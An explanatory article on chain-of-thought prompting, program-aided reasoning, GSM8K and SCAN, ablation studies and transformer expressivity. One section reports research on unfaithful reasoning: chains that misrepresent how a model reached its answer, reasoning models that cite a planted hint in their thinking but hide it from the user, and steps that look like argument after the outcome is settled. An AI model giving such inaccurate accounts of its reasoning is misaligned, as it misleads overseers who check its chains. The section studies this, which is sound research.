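# Chain-of-thought prompting, program-like reasoning steps, and the effect of training on code

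## What are chain-of-thought prompts and program-like steps?

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Usually the user puts a few worked examples before a question, and the model follows their pattern, working through the new question before answering it. The steps may be ordinary sentences, a list of smaller questions, or a computer program that separate software runs. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name for the prose version, which more than doubled the share of school mathematics problems that the largest models tested could solve. Methods that have the model write a program appeared the same year.

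### How a language model comes to an answer

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model predicts again. The model generates an answer, and any steps before it, by continuing the text that contains the question. Everything it writes becomes input for later predictions. Later steps can therefore use a correct intermediate result, but a mistake also stays in the input, even if later tokens contradict it.

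The ability to predict comes from training, which adjusts the model's parameters, the many millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The developers choose parameters $\Theta$ that make the following sum as large as possible over a huge body of text:

$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

Here $u_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. The sum grows when the model gives higher probability to the tokens that come next. The text needs no labels, so it can run to trillions of tokens, and it typically mixes web pages with mathematics and source code. The code share is the fraction of those tokens that are source code.

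Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller, more specific set of examples, such as questions with written solutions. Before 2022 this was the usual way to get a model to write worked steps. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and their solutions. It solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they fine-tuned the same model to output only the final answer, it solved 5.2%.

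In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training shifts the parameters toward the kind of output that scored well, so no example solutions are needed. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, the score can be simply +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Such training helped to produce "reasoning models", such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of steps without being prompted to. When Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) compared leading models in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, they asked the ordinary models to think step by step but left out the instruction for the reasoning models.

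A prompt is the text a user gives a trained model. In their survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Huang and Chang (2022) stress that prompting does not change the model's parameters. A prompt affects the output only while it is in the model's input. An exemplar is a worked example inside the prompt. In standard prompting, each exemplar is a question $x$ followed by its answer $y$, and the model directly answers a new question at the end of the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting adds reasoning steps $t$ between the question and answer, making each exemplar a triple $(x, t, y)$. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) have the model write programs, so each exemplar is a pair $(x, t)$ of a question and a program. The exemplars omit the answer because running the program produces it.

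### One problem in five forms

Suppose a shop has 23 boxes of 48 pens each. It sells 317 pens and packs the rest into 17 equal packs. How many pens go into each pack, and how many are left over?

After standard prompting, the model gives a **direct answer**: "46, with 5 left over."

It could also write a **single equation** and its result: (23 × 48 − 317) ÷ 17 = 46, remainder 5.

A **chain of thought** is a solution written out step by step in sentences: "There are 23 boxes of 48 pens, so the shop starts with 23 × 48 = 1,104 pens. It sells 317, which leaves 1,104 − 317 = 787. Since 17 × 46 = 782, each pack gets 46 pens, and 5 are left over."

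A **list of subquestions** cuts the problem up before solving any of it:

1. How many pens does the shop start with? 1,104.
2. How many remain after the sale? 787.
3. How many go into each of the 17 packs, and how many are left over? 46, with 5 left over.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) describes least-to-most prompting, in which the model writes subquestions and then answers them in order, with the earlier answers in its context.

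The last form is a **program**, here in the language Python:

```python
pens = 23 * 48
left = pens - 317
per_pack = left // 17
spare = left % 17
```

`//` divides and drops the remainder, and `%` gives the remainder. A Python interpreter, the software that runs the code, then computes `per_pack` as 46 and `spare` as 5. Every number in the program comes from the question, so the model never has to produce 1,104 or 787.

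In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) write that a program differs from an equation because it breaks the calculation into several steps and gives each quantity a meaningful name, such as `left` for the pens that remain. A chain of thought has both features too. To write an equation, a model has to work out the entire structure of the problem in one expression.

### Where each form goes wrong

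A solution can fail because its steps do not fit the question or because the arithmetic is wrong. Suppose the model writes 23 × 48 = 1,004 in its chain of thought instead of 1,104. The subtraction then gives 687, and the division gives 40 with a remainder of 7. Both later steps are calculated correctly, but the final answer is wrong because of the first error. The list of subquestions has the same weakness, since each answer feeds the next. Chen and colleagues note that if each addition has a 90% chance of being right, a chain of 50 additions comes out right less than 1% of the time. At the same rate, three operations in a row would succeed about 73% of the time.

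With the direct answer or the single equation, the model must do the same arithmetic in less text. The direct answer also shows no steps, so if it is wrong, a reader cannot tell whether the model multiplied incorrectly or forgot the sale.

The interpreter prevents arithmetic slips but doesn't fix a program that does not match the question. If the model takes 317 to be the number of pens remaining, it will write `left = 317`, and Python will return 18 with 11 left over, which is the correct result of the wrong division. A misreading can also produce the right numbers. Someone who takes "17 equal packs" to mean "packs of 17" still divides 787 by 17 and gets 46 and 5, but 46 is then the number of packs rather than the number of pens in each. A test that compares only numbers would mark this as correct.

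Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that had led LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, to a wrong answer on school mathematics problems. In 46% the reasoning was nearly right apart from something minor: a calculation error, a mix-up of symbols or one missing step. The other 54% misunderstood the question or were incoherent in serious ways. An interpreter could have repaired only some of the 46%, since it can't supply a missing step. Fifty chains from one 2022 model are weak evidence for an exact split, and today's models fail much less often, but the sample does show that calculation was not the only difficulty. Wei and colleagues also read 50 chains that ended in the right answer, and two of them had reached it by coincidence.

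### Traces and executors

The forms become easier to compare with two terms from Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*. The trace is whatever the model writes between question and answer, in prose or in code. The executor is whatever turns the trace into an answer. Formally, there is a trace generator $E$ and an executor $\rho$:

$$E:\mathcal{X}\to\Delta(\mathcal{Z}),\qquad \rho:\mathcal{X}\times\mathcal{Z}\to\Delta(\mathcal{Y})$$

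$\mathcal{X}$ is the set of questions, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of traces, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of answers, and $\Delta$ denotes probability distributions over a set. $E$ takes a question and returns a distribution over traces, because a model may write different steps on different tries. The executor takes the question and one trace and returns a distribution over answers. When the executor is a Python interpreter, this step is deterministic, so the program's output has probability 1 and every other answer has probability 0.

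| Method | Trace | Executor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | none | the model |
| Single equation | one expression | the model |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | steps in prose | the model |
| Least-to-most prompting | subquestions and their answers | the model, one subquestion at a time |
| In-model simulation | a program | the model |
| Program-aided reasoning | a program | a Python interpreter |

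In-model simulation is the least familiar entry. The model writes the four-line pens program and then, with no interpreter available, works out its output in text, finding that `pens` is 1,104, `left` is 787, and so on. This gives up the one clear advantage of a program, but it is useful in experiments because it combines a program-like trace with execution by the model itself. It can also fail through what Van Duijn and colleagues call a "knowing-doing gap", which appeared in tests of game play and planning from 2024 and 2025. A model writes a correct algorithm but makes mistakes in following it, losing track of the values that change from step to step. They add that people, too, can explain long division and still get 12,345 ÷ 42 wrong.

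In program-aided reasoning, the trace and the executor are clearly separate, because the model stops and other software takes over. When the reasoning is in prose, the distinction is partly a manner of speaking. A model that writes "23 × 48 = 1,104" is stating a step and carrying it out at the same time, and in Tong and colleagues' experiments the model produces the prose steps and the answer in a single uninterrupted run. Cobbe and colleagues used a mixed approach, training their models to mark calculations within ordinary prose so that a calculator could override the model and fill in the results. There the trace is prose, and the model is the executor for everything except the marked calculations.

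### Two tests: GSM8K and SCAN

Research in this area often uses two tests, GSM8K and SCAN. GSM8K, from Cobbe and colleagues, tests whether a model can solve grade-school word problems, like the one about pens, that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. SCAN, from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017), tests whether a system can turn commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three walks.

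GSM8K has about 8,500 problems written by people, and roughly 1,000 of them form the test set. The problems were hard for language models in 2021 but no longer are. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, gave 400 of them to two OpenAI models. GPT-4 solved 94.9% and the newer GPT-5 solved 97.4%. Scores can't rise much further because some of the questions are faulty. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% are, while Vendrow and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated about 5%.

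Some models have probably also seen the problems before. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a contamination measure to four small open-weight models and flagged between 21.2% and 78.1% of the GSM8K samples, depending on the model. It flagged none on a variant of the test that redefines the arithmetic operators. The paper attributes the contamination to the text of the original problems leaking into pre-training. A high score on GSM8K can therefore overstate how well a model reasons through new problems. Leakage affects comparisons of two prompts on the same model less, since both prompts benefit from it, though steps of any kind help less if the model has memorized the answers.

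SCAN is an artificial dataset in which a small grammar with 13 words generates all 20,910 commands, and each command has exactly one correct sequence built from six actions. When Lake and Baroni divided the commands randomly between training and testing, the best of their recurrent neural networks, a standard design for language tasks at the time, got 99.8% of the unseen commands right. When they trained the networks only on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that need 24 to 48, the best result fell to 20.8%. The training commands had included every word in the longer commands, but the networks usually failed to combine those words correctly at greater length. This "length split" became the standard test of whether a method has learned a rule or only surface features of its examples.

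### The two questions

Comparing chain-of-thought prompting with program-aided reasoning cannot show what program-like form adds to a model's reasoning, because the trace and the executor change together. A higher score may come from the code, the interpreter, or the combination. In-model simulation makes it possible to separate these effects because it changes only the trace or the executor, not both.

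The other question is whether training on code teaches a model to reason. Huang and Chang's survey cites three studies in which models with code in their training did better on reasoning tasks when they framed the reasoning as code. That improvement could come only from practice at writing code. The stronger claim is that code in pre-training improves multi-step reasoning in general, including prose reasoning about problems unrelated to software. Comparing finished models is a poor test of this claim because a model trained on more code usually also differs from its rivals in size, other training data and fine-tuning. A clean test needs models that differ only in the share of code in their training data.

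## How much does chain-of-thought prompting help, and which part of the chain does the work?

Wei and colleagues ran the founding experiment on reasoning steps written in prose, which provides a baseline for judging what code adds. They wrote eight exemplars by hand, each a simple word problem with a solution a few sentences long, and placed the same eight before every question in four sets of math word problems. For a fifth set, which is multiple choice, they used four worked examples from its training data. The control was standard prompting with the same exemplar questions. They ran both prompts on five families of models (OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2) without fine-tuning any of them. They also tested five commonsense tasks and two symbolic ones.

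These are some of their results on GSM8K, as the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
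| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |

PaLM beat the previous best score on GSM8K with eight examples in its prompt. That score, 55%, came from a GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues had fine-tuned on thousands of solutions and paired with a second model that evaluated its attempts.

### Size, difficulty and kind of task

Wei and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that chains help only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Chains tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA, at more than twice that size, gained under 8 points. The pattern is clearer in small models, as most of those under 10 billion parameters did worse with chains than without. The chains these small models wrote were fluent but illogical.

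Size alone was not enough either. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) mentions a preliminary test in which chains added little for the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, the model size needed for chains to help keeps shrinking as methods improve and developers fine-tune models for step-by-step work.

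The gain also grew with the number of steps a problem needs. MAWPS, one of the arithmetic sets, has four parts. On the part with one-step problems, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without chain-of-thought prompting. On the part with multi-step problems, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%. Some of that difference arises because a model at 94% has little room to improve. But text-davinci-002 lost 2 points on the one-step problems and gained 58 on the multi-step ones.

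Chain-of-thought prompting had mixed results on commonsense tasks. PaLM 540B rose from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, it gained under 2 points, and text-davinci-002 fell by 6. The gains were clearest on symbolic tasks. In one, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 7.6% to 99% on two-word names. The exemplars contained only two-word names, yet the model also solved 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names, where standard prompting failed almost completely. SCAN's length split tests the same ability to generalize to longer examples, on a larger scale.

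### What the chain does that other text does not

A chain of thought contains an equation, adds length, and mentions relevant facts, and any of these might explain the gain without step-by-step reasoning. Wei and colleagues tested these explanations with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see whether the effect remains. The scores below are for LaMDA 137B on GSM8K, where standard prompting solved 6.5% of problems and full chains solved 14.3%.

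When the exemplars showed only an equation before the answer, the model solved 5.4%. Writing down the calculation alone therefore doesn't help on these problems. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping pong game and 25% more in the next 20. The equation-only model wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, which treats minutes as points and also gets the sum wrong. With a chain, the model first worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second period, then added 4 and 5. On easier sets, where the equation follows directly from the question, equations did nearly as well as chains, with 35.1% against 36.7% on one set and 45.9% against 46.6% on another.

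Replacing the chain with **a row of dots** gave 6.4%, which is within noise of standard prompting. This tests whether the model only needs more tokens, and so more computation, before it answers. The test is weaker than it looks because Wei and colleagues matched the number of dots to the length of the equation, and a chain in prose is usually longer. Later work, described below, closed this gap.

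Finally, putting **the chain after the answer** gave 6.1%. The chain's position matters, whereas it would matter little if chains helped only because the exemplars activated relevant knowledge in the model. On the last-letter task, the scores were 77.5% with the chain first and 0% with the answer first. One would expect this because the model predicts each token from the text before it, so steps written after the answer cannot influence it.

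LaMDA gained less from chain-of-thought prompting than the strongest models did, so there was a smaller effect to analyze. Wei and colleagues ran the same three ablations on PaLM 540B and found the same pattern.

The wording of the chains mattered less than their presence. Two other members of the team wrote their own solutions to the same eight problems, and LaMDA solved 15.5% and 17.6% of the test problems with them. A deliberately terse set gave 11.1%, and three sets from GSM8K's own training data, written by hired workers, gave about 12.6% each. All of these scores are well above the 6.5% LaMDA reached without chains. The method can still be fragile outside arithmetic. On a task about tracking coin flips, LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's chains and 71.4% with another's. On a task that involved reversing a list of five items, two team members could not write a prompt that worked, while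 a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

### What the exemplars teach

Chain-of-thought prompting does not strictly need exemplars. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples, and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. The model wrote out its reasoning, and they included that reasoning in a second prompt to get the final answer. With text-davinci-002, this raised GSM8K accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%, compared with 48.7% in their run with the eight exemplars from Wei and colleagues.

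When a prompt has no worked examples, the sentence added to it has to ask for reasoning. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 such additions on the multi-step part of MAWPS, where the model solved 17.7% of problems from the plain question. "Let's think step by step" gave 78.7% and "Let's think" 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%. Exemplars from a different kind of task can do worse than "Let's think step by step" with no exemplars. With chains about commonsense questions in the prompt, the model solved only 27.0% of the same arithmetic problems.

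If a single sentence recovers most of the gain, the model must already be able to reason in steps, and exemplars may do little more than prompt it to do so. Wang and colleagues tested this by damaging the chains in Wei and colleagues' prompt in different ways and running text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems with each version. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many remain. A correct chain adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35. The "invalid" chain computes that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the right answer, 39.

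| Chain in the exemplars | GSM8K problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No chain (standard prompting) | 15.4 |
| Correct chain | 48.5 |
| Invalid reasoning, same people and numbers | 39.5 |
| Numbers in the wrong order | 35.8 |
| Words taken from another problem | 32.8 |
| Numbers that are not in the question | 27.5 |
| Words in the wrong order | 25.8 |
| Words and numbers both in the wrong order | 23.1 |
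| Words and numbers both unrelated to the question | 11.0 |

Wang and colleagues report that chains with invalid reasoning reached more than 80% of the performance of correct chains, which is true of the raw scores. Measured against standard prompting, invalid reasoning kept about 73% of the gain, so correct logic in the exemplars accounted for 9 of the 33 points gained. Making every chain irrelevant hurt performance far more, and the model did worse than with no chains. Of the 20 outputs they read from that condition, 15 had drifted to other subjects, such as cats and dogs or passengers on buses.

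When the model reached a right answer under the invalid prompt, it nearly always did so by sound steps instead of copying the bad logic, and its chains looked just like those it wrote after correct exemplars. Wang and colleagues infer that the model learned to reason during pre-training and that the exemplars mainly show it that its text should be in order and about the question. Damaging the exemplars mattered least for Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned on chains of thought for such tasks.

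*Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Chia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses four exemplars, each with a correct explanation followed by one labeled as wrong. A program makes the wrong explanation by shuffling the numbers in the correct one. On 500 GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 27.4% with standard prompting, 69.2% with ordinary chains and 79.0% with the contrasting pairs. On factual questions that require combining two facts, its score rose from 40.8% with ordinary chains to 56.8% with the pairs.

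*Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* attributes its gain to the model learning which mistakes to avoid, but its preliminary test gives some reason to doubt this. The test used five kinds of wrong explanation, including ones about a different person or with made-up numbers, and accuracy was between 76.0% and 80.2% for all five. If the model were learning to avoid a particular mistake, the kind of mistake ought to matter more. The main comparisons also lack a prompt with two correct explanations per exemplar, which would show how much of the gain comes from longer exemplars alone.

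### Which tasks gain

Most of this evidence comes from GSM8K, a math benchmark, and math is one of the areas where chains help most. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chains with direct answers, in 1,218 experiments. Chains raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chains and 56.1 without.

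Sprague and colleagues then ran 14 models on 20 datasets. The largest gains were 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, which consists of competition problems. Chain-of-thought prompting made almost no difference on questions about commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, they split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with one accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. An equals sign is a crude marker, and it can be in the response because the model chose to calculate, but the problems it picks out are the same kind that gained most in their other evidence.

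One exception was StrategyQA, where chain-of-thought prompting consistently helped 10 of the 14 models. Its yes-or-no questions require several facts, and its designers built it to reward splitting a question into parts.

To find out why chain-of-thought prompting helps with mathematics and logic, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. Planning turns the question into a formal description, such as a Python program for GSM8K, and execution works through that description to an answer. They had models write a plan and then either answer immediately or work through it step by step. On many datasets, a plan followed by an immediate answer gave only part of the benefit. Most of the gain came from writing out the execution as well. In most settings, having an outside program execute the plan worked better still.

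This seems at odds with the 50 wrong LaMDA chains that Wei and colleagues read, since in about half of them the model had misunderstood the question. Another 46% were nearly right, with 22% lacking one step, 16% having a number in the wrong place, and only 8% correct except for the arithmetic. A calculator that fixed every sum would have raised LaMDA's accuracy from 14.3% to 17.8%, and that of the three best models by only 2 or 3 points.

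The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Sprague and colleagues measured what chains add to models that can already plan a solution. Wei and colleagues examined the errors a weaker model still made when using a chain, and a chain does not help a model that has misread the problem. Execution also includes keeping track of what each intermediate number stands for, as well as doing the arithmetic.

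Larger models misread problems less often. Wei and colleagues sorted 45 errors by PaLM 62B into 20 misunderstandings, 18 missing steps and 7 others, and PaLM 540B got a substantial share of each group right. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6, while PaLM 540B converted the feet to 48 inches and divided by 6.

### Does the answer depend on the written chain?

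Chain-of-thought prompting can improve accuracy on average even if some chains misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Researchers call a chain faithful if it accurately reflects that process. Faithfulness matters to anyone who reads the steps to check the model.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the chains of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and checked whether its answers changed. They used eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 chains for each question. In one test, they cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer with half of the chain, or none of it, the missing part did not affect the result.

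How often the chain changed the answer depended heavily on the task. It did so more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model could already answer the science questions, and the chain was closer to a justification of its answers. These questions resemble the tasks on which Sprague and colleagues found no gain. A chain can also change many answers without improving accuracy much. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the chain affected answers more than on any task except AQuA, yet accuracy rose by only 1 point, so it must have spoiled about as many answers as it corrected.

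In a second test, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into one sentence of the chain and let the model continue from there. One AQuA question asks what share of a population owns at least four televisions if 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67% from the options. The answer followed the altered text, as it should if the model uses its chain. The ranking of tasks was nearly the same as in the truncation test.

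They also replaced chains with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest chain the model had written for the question. Accuracy did not rise on any task, so extra tokens without content did not help these models. Wei and colleagues found the same in their weaker dots ablation. The least reassuring finding is that larger and more capable models relied less on their chains on most tasks, presumably because they could answer more questions without them.

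More recent studies often use hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint toward an option it did not choose, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers look for an acknowledgment of this in the chain. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied hint tests to reasoning models from several developers. A language model acting as judge rated 69.7% of the responses faithful, while a pipeline that used keyword patterns and another model rated 82.6% faithful. The two results differ by about 13 points, so neither deserves much weight as an exact rate.

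A second result is clearer, although it comes from keyword counts. Reasoning models write a long chain of "thinking" and then a separate answer for the user. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its thinking and 0.0% of its answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8% and 5.3%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the use of hints to measure faithfulness. It argues that a chain can be faithful without naming the hint, and that looking for particular words can also mislead in the other direction, because a chain may mention a hint that didn't influence the reasoning. If this objection is right, the hint test measures whether a chain discloses the hint, and testing whether the steps produce the answer calls for something like Lanham and colleagues' interventions.

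*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) applies that approach one step at a time. After each step in a chain, it estimates a value, meaning how well the model can be expected to do if it continues from there. A step counts as consequential if it changes the value by at least 0.1 and the change lasts. Without a hint, the model's responses typically contained at least one consequential step. With a hint in the prompt, most responses contained none, and even the steps that mentioned the hint were not consequential. These chains still read like arguments, although the outcome was settled before the first step. Switching on a model's thinking mode raised the share of responses that already had a high value at the first step from 24% to 61%. Much of the improvement from thinking therefore appears in responses that were likely to succeed from the start, where a reader could not point to a single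 step that produced the solution.

### Chain-of-thought prompts today

The models in the 2022 experiments answered directly unless prompted otherwise. Developers now train even ordinary models on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning, and these models often write chains of thought without being asked, as reasoning models do. Leading models also solve nearly all of GSM8K, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

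Whether chain-of-thought prompts still help now depends on the baseline. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, noticed that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing prevented the model from reasoning when it was supposed to answer directly. They compared two direct-answer baselines. In the *requested* baseline, the prompt asks for the final answer without any working. In the *forced* baseline, the researchers write the opening of the answer and cut the model off after 16 tokens, which leaves no room for steps. The chain-of-thought condition used the sentence from Kojima and colleagues.

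Across 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), 43% of the answers in the requested baseline on GSM8K ran longer than 16 tokens. About 63% of those long answers contained real reasoning steps, even though the models had been told not to work the problem out. The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship, run with its reasoning mode off. On competition mathematics, it gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought prompting against the requested baseline and 16.0 against the forced one. On a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, the gains were 1.4 and 6.1 points.

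The steps still help a great deal, but the instruction to write them helps little because the model writes them anyway. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. On GSM8K, Ariel and colleagues found that more accurate models gained less from chains than weaker ones with the requested baseline, but more with the forced one. For about one pair of models in five, the choice of baseline changed which model gained more. Neither baseline is perfect, and the forced one starts the model's reply for it, which can change how the model answers.

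This casts some doubt on the averages that Sprague and colleagues collected from the literature, but less on their own experiments, where they checked that direct prompts put the answer early in the output. The 2022 results are probably unaffected, because Wei and colleagues' control prompt used answer-only exemplars. Ariel and colleagues found that five such exemplars cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%.

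The evidence suggests that chain-of-thought prompts help little or not at all when a model's reasoning is switched on. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Meincke and colleagues that found minimal benefit from the prompts, since these models generate chains anyway. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) raises the possibility that the prompts now interfere, but notes that they are still a standard way of evaluating new models.

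Worked examples can make a model's reasoning worse. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a reasoning model that received a solved problem about using the digits 1 to 8 to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible. The solution split the digits into two groups that each sum to about 18. The new question also used the digits 1 to 8 but asked about divisibility by 22. The model carried over the two sums of 18, although a number is divisible by 22 only if its last digit is even and the alternating sum of its digits is a multiple of 11.

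## Why can written steps extend what a model computes, and how are they like the trace of a program?

Chains of thought help most on problems whose steps depend on one another, such as multi-step arithmetic. Part of the reason is probably the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer does a fixed amount of step-by-step work for each token, so a long calculation may need many tokens.

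### A fixed number of layers per token

A transformer is a stack of layers that keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in its input. Each layer updates every hidden state in two steps. Attention first gathers information from the hidden states that the layer below produced for earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then combines what attention gathered. After the top layer, the last token's hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and the model makes one for each token it writes.

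*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats a forward pass as a shallow circuit, because a longer input gives each layer more to process in parallel but doesn't add layers. If every step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, one pass can complete only a limited number of steps.

Writing a token gets around this limit. Each layer reads only from the layer below, so the lower layers cannot use an intermediate result that appears in the top layer. Once the model writes the result down, the bottom layer receives it as input on the next pass, and the whole stack can build on it. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2023) describes this as an "effective depth" that grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

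### The parity of eight bits

Parity is the standard small example. The task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s (answer 1) or an even number (answer 0). For the string 10110101, a model can write down the parity of the bits so far after each bit:

| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

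A 1 in the input flips the parity and a 0 leaves it unchanged. The last entry is 1, which is correct because the string has five 1s. Each entry depends on only two tokens, the previous entry and the current bit, however long the string is.

The same calculation as a Python program is:

```python
state = 0
for bit in [1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1]:
    if bit == 1:
        state = 1 - state
```

Recording `state` after each turn of the loop gives 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, the second row of the table. Programmers call this record an execution trace, a narrower term than "trace" as Tong and colleagues use it. The execution trace exists only inside the interpreter in program-aided reasoning, but the model writes it out during in-model simulation.

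The program is also a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. If $q_i$ is the state after symbol $\sigma_i$, a transition function $\delta$ determines each state from the one before:

$$q_i=\delta(q_{i-1},\sigma_i)$$

For parity, the machine has two states, 0 and 1. It starts in state 0, and $\delta(q,\sigma)$ is $q+\sigma$ modulo 2. The written digits are the states $q_1$ to $q_8$.

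The coin-flip task of Wei and colleagues is a parity problem stated in words. A coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others do not, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. The example chains of thought in their prompt count the flips and then check whether the count is odd, instead of tracking the coin from person to person. A model can therefore solve the same task by writing the trace of a different procedure.

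### What the theorems prove

Theorists describe the limits of a single pass with complexity classes, which are sets of problems that need similar resources. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. The number of gates in these circuits can grow only polynomially with the input length, and each gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. $\mathsf{NC}^1$ allows circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe that $\mathsf{NC}^1$ contains problems outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$, but nobody has proved it.

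Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the problems a transformer can solve change with the number of tokens it writes before answering. Their results for an input of length $n$ are:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to $\log n$ |
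| About $n$ | Everything a finite automaton can solve, and some harder problems |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

They found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. With about $n$ steps the gain is clear, because a transformer without steps cannot imitate every finite automaton unless $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ are equal. The general result is

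$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\subseteq\mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

Here $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ is the set of problems that some transformer solves with $t(n)$ written steps. The left side means that a transformer with that many steps can solve any problem that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, solves in $t(n)$ steps. The right side means that a computer whose memory grows with $t(n)+\log n$ can solve any problem that the transformer solves.

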